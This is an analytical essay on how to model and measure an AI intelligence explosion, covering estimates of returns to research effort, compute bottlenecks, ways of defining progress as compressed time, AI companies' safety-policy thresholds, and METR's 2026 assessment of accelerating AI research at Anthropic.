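Every quantity in the model has a unit. Computing power is measured in operations per second. To measure efficiency, a researcher picks a task and a pass mark and records how much computing power successive systems need to reach it. If last year's system needed 100 units and this year's needs 25, efficiency has quadrupled. Multiplying physical computing power by efficiency gives effective compute, which Tadepalli measures by the number of researchers whose work it could do.

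Chan and colleagues give an example of such a count. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate around 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that amounts to one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Allowing a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million. If the error stays the same over time, it changes *C* but not the growth of *A*, so it cannot turn an accelerating process into a slowing one.

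The returns also survive a change of scale that would undermine a claim about intelligence. Suppose someone records efficiency as the square of the usual number. A rise from 1 to 2 becomes a rise from 1 to 4, so the same research seems to produce twice as many doublings, and returns of 2 seem to become 4. But the chips still run the same number of researchers, so labour now grows only with the square root of recorded efficiency. Tadepalli, who notes that the level of technology has no natural units, multiplies the returns by the rate at which efficiency converts into labour. That rate has halved, so the two changes cancel. The result is how many times the workforce doubles when research doubles, and the workforce can be rescaled only by changing what counts as a researcher.

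The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse extended this kind of counting to all the world's research in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year because nearly all of it comes from people. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI research labour was growing about 25-fold a year, combining growth in the computing power used to train models, growth in the computing power used to run them, and progress in algorithms. They concluded that AI labour was growing more than 500 times faster than human labour.

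The figure of 500 comes from comparing percentage growth over one year. A quantity that grows 25-fold a year doubles every 2.6 months, and one that grows 4 percent a year doubles every 18 years, so the ratio of their doubling times is only about 80. The argument works with either number. If AI labour is now 1 percent of human labour, total research effort rises by 28 percent in the first year, more than fivefold in the second and about 21-fold in the third.

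One critic replied that the comparison counts better computers and methods for AI researchers but not for human researchers, whose tools also improve every year. This is a fair objection to the ratio, but it barely changes the conclusion. If better tools doubled the output of human researchers every year, AI labour that began at 1 percent of the total would still overtake them within two years. The critic also doubted that the growth rates would last, since investors would spend less on computing power if algorithms stopped improving. This objection is stronger, because the 25-fold figure multiplies together trends that could all fail at once.

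MacAskill and Moorhouse also argued that software progress might speed itself up even without new chips, citing evidence that doubling research effort more than doubles performance in four kinds of software. The critic answered that these kinds of software were much narrower than AI research, and that two of them had only ten and four years of data. One of the pair replied that ideas might run out sooner in a narrow field, such as draughts programs, than in a broad one, and put the chance of a software-only explosion at perhaps 40 percent. The pair's main argument required only that AI's contribution to research at some point match people's while still growing fast.

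### Estimates of the returns to research effort

Researchers estimate the returns by comparing how fast a type of software has improved with how fast the effort going into it has grown. Besides Eth and Davidson, three groups have published such estimates for AI or chess. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho included theirs in a 2024 survey of methods. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses data on computer vision, the recognition of images by machines. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covers computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

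| Estimate | Software studied | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | none | 1 to 4 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90 percent interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71, so it is consistent with both a quick fizzle and a violent explosion. Only the interval for language models excludes 1.

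Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for the three fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency would then take 76 percent as long as the last, compared with 71 percent in the invented case, and they use this to project a tenfold speed-up of AI progress. But a λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Jones had assumed that λ could not exceed 1 because researchers get in each other's way. The ratio λ/β may still be about right, but the separate values, which determine how quickly the doublings shorten, look unreliable.

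Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. They measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, but ideas cross between fields. For example, computer vision inspired language models' use of residual connections, which pass information past some layers of a network. A count of papers on language therefore misses some of the effort that improved language models. If the missing effort grew more slowly than the effort they counted, the true returns are higher than their estimate.

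They also estimated the returns another way, using figures for OpenAI from after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of training software about threefold. They estimated that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so they gave it two-thirds of the weight in research effort. By that measure, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, and the returns come to about 0.96. If staff were the only input, the same figures would give 1.3. Whether the estimate falls above or below the threshold therefore depends on what counts as research effort.

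The decision is hard because AI research needs computing power as well as thought. In an explosion, the number of AI researchers would multiply while the computing power for their experiments stayed the same. If research effort depends on both inputs in the proportions above, doubling the researchers alone raises effort by only 26 percent, which is a third of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates by three. This lowers the central value to 0.63 for language models and 0.42 for computer vision, both too low for an explosion. If neither input could substitute for the other, research effort would grow only as fast as the computing power for experiments, and no value of λ/β would be high enough.

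Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 if two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and above 1 if either can largely replace the other. They got 2.58 when they counted all computing power used for research, which implies that labour could replace it. When they instead counted experiments at the scale of the largest models, they got −0.10, which is zero within the margin of error and implies that labour could not replace computing power.

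The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what works in the largest models from small experiments. Chan and colleagues say they sometimes already can, and that more research might improve such extrapolation. They also explain why more efficient algorithms would not remove the bottleneck by themselves. A twofold improvement halves the compute needed for both experiments and the largest training runs, so companies train bigger models and the relevant experiments grow with them.

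Ho and Whitfill suggest settling the question with experiments, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Such experiments would test the crucial assumption much more directly than another estimate from historical data. But an experiment at the scale of the largest models costs as much as training one of those models, which only a few companies can afford.

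The form of the equation is also in doubt. Economists built it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply research effort many times over in a year. With enough researchers, the equation allows any amount of progress in five minutes, but real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

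### More researchers or better ones

Even if the returns are well above 1, the model describes an increase in the number of AI researchers, whereas most people who worry about an intelligence explosion imagine machines getting smarter. Ord therefore calls the modelled process an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay on topic, would arguably have little effect on the world.

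Chan and colleagues show that the derivation depends on what *A* measures. If *A* measures how efficiently a company can run a system of a given ability, *L* = *CA* is simple arithmetic, because doubling the efficiency doubles the number of copies. If *A* instead measures how efficiently the company can train a system of a given ability, a higher *A* produces better systems rather than more of them, and *L* = *CA* holds only if each gain in ability is worth a proportionate increase in numbers. They call this assumption potentially questionable. But existing estimates of the returns for AI use training efficiency, so they fit the version of the argument that needs the assumption.

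The assumption also brings back the scale objection. We need an exchange rate between quality and quantity to say how many researchers a better researcher is worth, and the equation does not include one. MacAskill and Moorhouse need the same exchange rate when they include growth in training computing power in their 25-fold figure, because larger training runs make models more able rather than more numerous.

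Ord has a good reason to treat the labour explosion as a rough lower bound, since having the option of making AI more intelligent cannot make the best available path worse. But actual progress could fall below this bound if AI cannot do all the research or if experiments run short of computing power. The bound also applies only to the amount of research done, not to what the research achieves. Ord accepts that nobody has yet modelled an intelligence explosion.

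If research labour grows to infinity, a defender can argue from labour to intelligence without fixing a scale, because Ord proved that the logarithm of a quantity that grows to infinity does so too. In the invented laboratory with returns of 2, the base-two logarithm of efficiency is 1 after 12 months, 2.5 after 24, 6.1 after 36 and 10.8 after 40, and it goes to infinity in month 41, just as efficiency does. A critic who says that intelligence rises only with the logarithm of research labour would still have to accept an infinite rise in intelligence in month 41.

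But growth that is faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite may no longer be faster than exponential under a different measure. Ord gives an example in which each AI researcher's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because everyone benefits a little from everyone else's work. Suppose the number of researchers starts at 1,024 and reaches about a million after one period and about a trillion after two. The base-2 logarithms are 10, 20 and 40, which is ordinary exponential growth. Taking the logarithm again gives 3.3, 4.3 and 5.3, a steady rise of one per period. Ray Kurzweil thought this pattern more plausible than growth to infinity, because a finite world could hardly produce infinite knowledge.

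In the usual equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time, so the distinction between the two hardly matters. It matters a great deal once improvement takes time. Ord argues that growth is then normally faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Real laboratories are therefore least likely to produce the kind of explosion that would still be an explosion on a logarithmic scale. The more realistic kind can look like an explosion on one scale of intelligence and like steady progress on another. This does not weaken the claim about labour, because the number of researchers does not depend on the scale of intelligence.

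An infinite amount of labour also does not have to produce an infinite amount of anything else, because other measures may have a ceiling. Ord gives the example of effective compute. If performance levels off on tasks that a computer cannot mark, efficiency could grow as far as it can, even to infinity, without producing a system that is more capable than a human across the board.

### Why many weak researchers may not replace a strong one

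*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, tries to repair this part of the model. Tadepalli uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If research labour is a single quantity, enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and so it is equally implausible that enough copies of a weak AI could always replace a strong one.

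Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much output AI gets from a unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Computing power here means only what the company uses to run AI researchers. The tasks complement each other, so faster coding is of limited use without well-chosen experiments.

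If efficiency improves without capability, people become the bottleneck. However many AI researchers there are, human staff still have to do the remaining tasks, and at best they can concentrate on those. The most that research can speed up depends on how far extra work on some tasks can make up for less on others. Tadepalli's central assumption is an elasticity of 0.61, where 0 means that one task can never make up for another. The formula gives these limits for unlimited AI labour:

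| Share of tasks that only people can do | Largest speed-up with an elasticity of 0 | Largest speed-up with an elasticity of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 367 times |
| 1% | 100 times | About 134,000 times |

For progress to keep accelerating, the share of human-only tasks has to shrink fast enough to keep raising the limit.

If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, a company has a fixed amount of AI labour and spreads it over more and more tasks. Suppose it has 1,000 people, and its computers can do the work of another 1,000. Its research effort can never exceed that of 2,000 researchers, even if AI can do every task. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, a fixed workforce makes slower and slower progress. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among the AIs doing research.

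An explosion therefore needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough, and fast progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other. Tadepalli calculates returns to research for each, and both have to exceed 1. The efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, as in the simpler model. The capability returns are the number of times the limit in the table doubles instead.

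### How close the two conditions are

To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli combines four measurements of progress on fixed tasks. The measurement closest to the model, which gets half the weight, is the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. That fall was about 3.2-fold a year after allowing for better hardware. Three measurements of training efficiency share the other half. Dividing the weighted average by the growth in AI companies' research staff gives 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

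The efficiency returns would be about 1.4 using the science questions alone, but about 0.1 using the lowest of the other three measurements. That lowest measurement comes from a study in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, but innovations that help more at larger scale produced 2,700-fold of it, leaving only 2.6-fold for the others. A software explosion would have to proceed without larger scale, and it is unclear how many of the past gains companies would have found with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues say historical estimates may be too high for the same reason, but may also be too low because most leave out gains from later stages of training and from better software around the model.

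Estimating the capability returns takes more steps, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Staff at Anthropic have sorted its research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but they published only totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons, and assumes that a system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. The estimate then depends on how much research work consists of long tasks. From 96 tasks that METR had timed people doing, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. Out of 100 hours of human-only work, 40 would remain after one doubling, 16 after two and about 6.5 after three.

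Only part of this progress would continue in a software explosion, because companies also lengthened horizons by using more computing power for training. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to software, which gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

The high figure does not depend much on the assumption about how well tasks can substitute for each other. Tadepalli took this assumption from general models of the economy because no direct estimate exists. If tasks could not substitute for each other at all, the capability returns would still be about 1.35. They would be about 1.4 if each doubling of the horizon automated only 30 percent of the remaining work, the figure that comes from fitting the same data from one hour upwards. Under both pessimistic assumptions, they would drop to about 0.5.

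The more worrying assumption is that a task's length determines how hard it is to automate, since current systems do badly at some open-ended tasks that take a person only a few days. If choosing research questions stays difficult for AI, it will make up more and more of the work left to humans even as time horizons grow, and the capability returns will be lower than estimated. Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on which tasks are likely to stay hard to automate.

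Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range of published values:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Efficiency and capability returns both above 1 | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49 percent is the share of runs in which the inputs met the conditions, so it depends on how wide a range Tadepalli gave each input. Tadepalli warns against reading it as an even chance of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of runs, which makes it the likelier bottleneck. This finding depends less on the exact threshold.

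Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether a run ends in an explosion, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress exploded, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. If the central estimate is right, a government in the model could prevent an explosion by reducing the efficiency returns by about 6 percent.

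Returns just above 1 would also produce a very mild explosion. In the invented laboratory, suppose λ is still 1 and the first doubling still takes 12 months, but returns are 1.07 instead of 2. Each doubling then takes about 96 percent as long as the one before. After 11 years, the doubling time has shrunk from 12 months to 6, and the software is about 40,000 times as efficient. Growth still accelerates, and the equation still reaches infinity after about 23 years, but the software might well hit a physical or practical limit before the acceleration becomes dramatic. The 49 percent includes runs with returns of 1.07 as well as runs with returns of 2, although they describe very different futures.

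The model leaves out some things that could make an explosion more likely and some that could prevent one. It omits the computing power that experiments need, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. It also never allows AI to do every task, so it does not describe full automation, which some forecasters expect within a few years. Its own opening example casts doubt on how it handles quality. Within a single task, the model treats doing the work superbly as equivalent to doing more of it adequately. If an AI became much better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count this as a gain in efficiency, as if the company had bought more computers. Tadepalli thinks this assumption is more tolerable for one task than for research as a whole. That is reasonable for debugging code, but for choosing what to work on, the assumption again implies that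 enough first-year students could match Radford.

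## 2026: years of AI progress compressed into months

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses "advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". Nobody has a unit for measuring research advances, so the definition instead compares how long they take when AI does research with how long they would have taken without it.

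Other recent definitions keep more of Good's idea. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the interviewers described AI that develops more advanced AI, which does the same "even faster and better than the last time", until capabilities are beyond our comprehension. Unlike Chan and colleagues' definition, this one requires each round to be quicker than the last and the final capabilities to be far beyond ours.

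### Reading progress off the calendar

Suppose that without AI's help, researchers would build systems whose scores double each year, from 2 in year 1 to 1,024 in year 10. With AI's help, their systems score 2 in year 1, 16 in year 2 and 1,024 in year 3. To see how far ahead the researchers are, we find the year in which they would have reached each score without AI.

Let *s*(*t*) be the date at which human-only research would have reached the level that AI-assisted research reaches at date *t*. Here *s*(1) is 1, *s*(2) is 4 and *s*(3) is 10. The researchers made three years of progress between dates 1 and 2 and six between dates 2 and 3, so their speed-up factor rose from three to six.

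| Year | AI-assisted score | Logarithm of score | 1 − 1/score | Year in which human-only research gets there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 0.9375 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.9990 | 10 |

The last column is the same whichever measure we use. On the logarithmic scale, the human-only systems score 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a score of 4 still belongs to year 4. The same is true for any change of scale that preserves order. If *H* is the human-only path and *C* the AI-assisted one, *s*(*t*) is the date for which *H*(*s*(*t*)) = *C*(*t*), and the equation still holds for that date when we rescale both sides.

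So compression can be measured without a scale of intelligence. We only need to be able to tell whether two systems are equally capable and, if not, which is better. The result is a number of years, so "three years of progress in one" has a fixed meaning even if "three times as capable" does not.

The constant tenfold speed-up that Ord considers dangerous is the simplest case. If human-only research follows *A*(*t*), AI-assisted research follows *A*(10*t*), which gives a decade of human-only progress every year. Other things would not speed up as much. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person at a time. So how much faster AI progresses than processes like these matters in its own right.

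### Ten times the pace after 17 months

Chan and colleagues also project how fast the compression might grow. They start from the point when AI does all AI research, and assume that the first doubling of software quality then takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. Given their averages for the returns to research effort, each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Within nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

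Working through the same sums shows when the compression happens:

| Doublings since full automation | Months that have passed | Months the same progress takes at today's pace | Length of the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 2.6 months |
| 6 | 15.1 | 27 | 1.1 months |
| 9 | 17.2 | 40.5 | 15 days |

After ten months, the laboratory is only three months ahead of where today's pace would have taken it. After 17 months, it is almost two years ahead. By then it has made about three and a half years of progress, an average speed-up of 2.4.

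The equation continues past ten. With the same numbers, software quality becomes infinite in month 19, less than two months later, so something the equation leaves out must limit growth almost at once. Chan and colleagues say that physical and computational limits must eventually push the returns below 1, and that it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

The projection assumes that the returns stay constant until the tenfold mark and that neither computing power nor data runs short. It also uses a λ of 1.40, which Jones's reasoning about duplicated work would rule out. If λ is 1 and the returns are the same, the tenfold pace arrives modestly later, after about 23 months instead of 17. The assumption that nothing has to wait is more doubtful. Training one of the largest models can take three months or more, and from the third doubling onwards, each doubling in the projection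 takes less time than that. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could keep improving the same model after its main training, or that more efficient methods could shorten the training itself, but they say it is unclear how much either would help.

A lack of data could also hold some abilities back. Chan and colleagues say internet text will not keep up with even today's pace beyond 2028. Models can learn from their own attempts in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the results, but feedback in biology is slower, noisier and more expensive.

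### A history that nobody observes

The main drawback of measuring progress in time is that it means comparing what happened with what would have happened without AI. No company runs a second laboratory without AI to provide that comparison.

Chan and colleagues use today's pace as their baseline, as if software quality would otherwise keep doubling every 4.5 months. But today's pace depends on staff and computing power that grow every year, and it already includes some help from AI. By their own equation, a human staff of fixed size could not keep it up. With β at about 1, such a staff would raise software quality by roughly the same amount every month. If going from 1 to 2 took 4.5 months, going from 1 to 512, the level after nine doublings, would take 511 times as long, or about 190 years.

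AI's 17 months of work amount to either three and a half or 190 years of progress, depending on what we assume people would have done otherwise. Both figures are correct, and changing the scale of capability would not bring them closer, because the difference comes from that assumption.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, chose a baseline with fixed staff. They wrote it for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Their "progress multiplier" is the number of weeks of work without any AI newer than 2024 that would be worth one week of work with it. They then asked how long a fixed number of human researchers, with fixed hardware, would take to get from each milestone to the next:

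| From | To | Human-only years, median | 80 percent interval | Multiplier at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 1.5 to 10 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 2.3 to 380 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Superintelligence | 95 | 2.4 to 1,000,000 | 250 |

For the first step, they also allowed a 15 percent chance that it takes no time. The medians add up to 118 years, which their simulation compresses into about one year. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and the last interval reflects this, since its upper end is about 400,000 times its lower end. The multiplier is precisely defined, but nobody can estimate how long people would take to build something that no person understands yet.

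If human-only research would level off, *s* may not exist. Suppose that people working without AI would build systems that score 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, never reaching 2, and that AI-assisted research produces one that scores 3. No date in the human-only history matches that score. We could say that AI achieved more than people would have in any number of years, but that doesn't give us a speed.

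A subtler problem arises when people estimate the human-only path by continuing a past trend. Suppose systems score 1, 2 and 3 in three successive years with little help from AI, and 5 in the fourth year with a lot of help. If the straight line had continued, people alone would have reached 5 in year 5, so the fourth year contained two years of progress. Someone else records two to the power of each score, which gives 2, 4, 8 and 32. The first two gaps are 2 and 4. If the gaps had kept growing by 2, people alone would have reached 14 in year 4, 22 in year 5 and 32 in year 6, so the fourth year contained three years of progress, although the systems are the same.

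This does not contradict the proof. Rescaling leaves *s* unchanged once the human-only path is settled, but anyone who extends a trend must first choose a scale on which the trend looks simple. The scale objection therefore applies again whenever AI-assisted systems have passed everything in the record, which is when the claim becomes interesting.

One solution is to compare progress with an actual past period. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), forecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be a threefold acceleration, so a year of the earlier progress would take four months. Effective compute has a unit and the baseline is on record, so people can settle the question without estimating a hypothetical baseline.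 But a company could also bring about much of the change by buying three times as many chips, and the question doesn't distinguish that from acceleration caused by AI doing research.

### A different date for each ability

A single speed-up factor assumes that AI-assisted and human-only research would produce the same systems in the same order, which they probably would not. Suppose that in 2030, AI-assisted research produces a system that proves theorems as well as a human-only system from 2045 would, but chooses research questions only as well as one from 2032. The human-only system of 2045 would choose questions better, and the one from 2032 would be worse at proofs, so no year in the human-only history has a system with that combination. We can give one date for each ability, or a range from 2032 to 2045. To give a single date, we would have to weight the abilities, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's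 objection to weighting applies again.

Measures of AI progress already give different speed-ups for the same years. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, with a 90 percent acceleration in April 2024. On METR's time horizon, the acceleration was 40 percent and came in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with models that reason at length before answering, and with companies' greater use of reinforcement learning. These figures describe the whole trend, not how much AI contributed to it.

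The sensible course is to name the abilities that matter for the decision at hand. A government worried about hacking, for example, needs to know how much AI progress in hacking has sped up. "Years of AI progress in months" then becomes several narrower claims, some of which may be true and others false.

### How fast, but not how far

With a constant speed-up, such as *s*(*t*) = 10*t*, every year brings the same ten years of progress. Thorstad calls this "accelerated growth", and the original hypothesis goes beyond it. In Chan and colleagues' projection, the pace does keep increasing, because better software supplies more researchers, but their definition would also cover a single jump to a faster pace.

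A speed-up also doesn't show where progress ends. At ten times the pace, AI progress would reach a plateau ten times sooner, but that plateau might be far beyond what people can do or only just beyond it. If human-only research would have added little between 2035 and 2045, compressing those ten years into one would also add little.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues try to supply the missing distance by measuring it against the differences between people. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a superintelligence as an AI that, at virtually every cognitive task, exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. It defines a "superintelligent AI researcher" in the same way, using the gap between the best and the median researcher at a leading company.

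This improves on "orders of magnitude more intelligent", because we can point to the two people who mark the ends of the ruler. But "twice the distance" compares gaps, as Chalmers's mouse did, so it needs at least an interval scale. An example shows how much depends on which one. Suppose the median professional produces work worth 1 unit and the best produces 8, and that on a test of the same skill they score 60 and 90 percent:

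| Measure | Median | Best human | Twice the gap above the best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of work | 1 | 8 | 22 |
| Doublings of value | 0 | 3 | 9, which is a value of 512 |
| Correct answers | 60% | 90% | 150%, which is impossible |

In the 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland measured skill roughly by the value of a person's labour. They wrote that the AI is twice as far above the best human researcher, "in log space", as the best is above the median. They also described it as two doublings further above the best than the best is above the median. These two versions agree only if the best researcher is worth four median ones. If the best is worth eight, the AI is worth 512 median researchers under the first version and 256 under the second.

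The approach works better for the narrower skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them, which the AI Futures Project calls research taste. One of the project's inputs is the ratio of a top researcher's value per experiment to a median researcher's. That is a real ratio, at least if someone can measure what an experiment contributed. The project considers this more natural than Davidson and Houlden's method of converting every improvement into extra parallel workers, and it avoids implying that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one.

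In the project's median case, better research taste alone does not sustain an explosion, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of the simulations, the doublings got faster. The model also includes growing computing power, and it gives a 26 percent chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. Lifland's own estimate is 30 percent. Both figures are for superintelligence at every cognitive task, so they depend on the step from research skill to general ability, which the project says is very rough.

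### Thresholds stated as speeds

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used accelerated AI progress as a threshold in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its highest level for self-improvement at either a superhuman research agent or a fivefold speed-up, in which an improvement as large as the step between two of its model generations would take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, set its highest research threshold at two average years of progress in one year. It measured progress by growth in the effective compute used to train the world's best model, and based the average on the period from early 2018 to early 2024.

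OpenAI's threshold relies on a pair of models that anyone can compare, and Anthropic's relies on effective compute, so neither needs a scale of intelligence. Both use a baseline from the past. But requiring that progress take a fifth of the time, sustained for months, would give a late warning if progress accelerates as Chan and colleagues project. In their calculation, the pace reaches five times today's after about 15 months, ten times after 17 and infinity after 19. By the time a company had confirmed several months at the fivefold pace, the calculated pace would already have reached infinity.

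Both companies also had lower thresholds, described in terms of labour. Anthropic's was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher, and OpenAI's was a model as useful as giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. These thresholds can give earlier warning, but a company can meet them without much change in the pace of progress.

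In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey was small and coarse, and the argument left out the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it. That omission matters here because AI could compress years of progress into months without full automation. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

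### Twice as fast as which years?

The best estimate of an actual speed-up comes from the same investigation, in which METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

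The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or about two years of past progress per year. The 95 percent interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

Since nobody can observe the human-only path, METR used a recent trend in its place. If Epoch's figure is right, that trend was already fast, with the index rising 1.9 times as quickly after April 2024 as in the two years before. Progress at Anthropic that is about twice as fast as the recent trend would then be about 3.6 times as fast as the earlier one. This estimate is rough, because it multiplies a figure for the best model from any company by one for Anthropic's own models.

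The baseline's end date matters just as much. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's index in April, after the release of Claude Mythos Preview. If the old trend ends with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it ends one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second figure depends on the jump between two models released two months apart, and one good release should not count as a new trend.

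METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It had no decisive evidence about the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

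The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz drew a stronger conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He writes that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation is indeed naive, because one measured speed-up, somewhere between 1.3 and 3, is consistent with both a pace that keeps rising and a jump to a new steady pace. Only a series of such measurements could distinguish an explosion from Ord's constant multiple.

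### Code, staff time and a test of invention

Anthropic publishes many other figures about automation, which is easier to measure than a speed-up of progress. Its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Chan and colleagues cite a later figure showing that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August.

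None of these is a speed-up factor. Anthropic itself says that eight times as much code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A reader worked through a simple case in reply to a post by Thomas Kwa of METR about what the figure implies for a researcher's total output. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day coding and half on everything else, and each result needs both in fixed proportions. Even instant coding would then only double the number of results, and the amount of code with it. An eightfold rise must therefore mean that coding used to take up most of the day, or that people now write a lot of code they would not have bothered to write by hand.

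Output per person also differs from progress, which depends on computing power too. In March, 130 research staff at Anthropic gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive as they would be without AI, though the company suspected the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress through staff productivity would take about ten times the observed gain, or roughly a 40-fold increase. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a 40-fold increase would far more than double the pace, and that about a fivefold increase would be enough. These estimates differ by a factor of eight, so even an exact measure of staff productivity would leave the speed-up of progress very uncertain.

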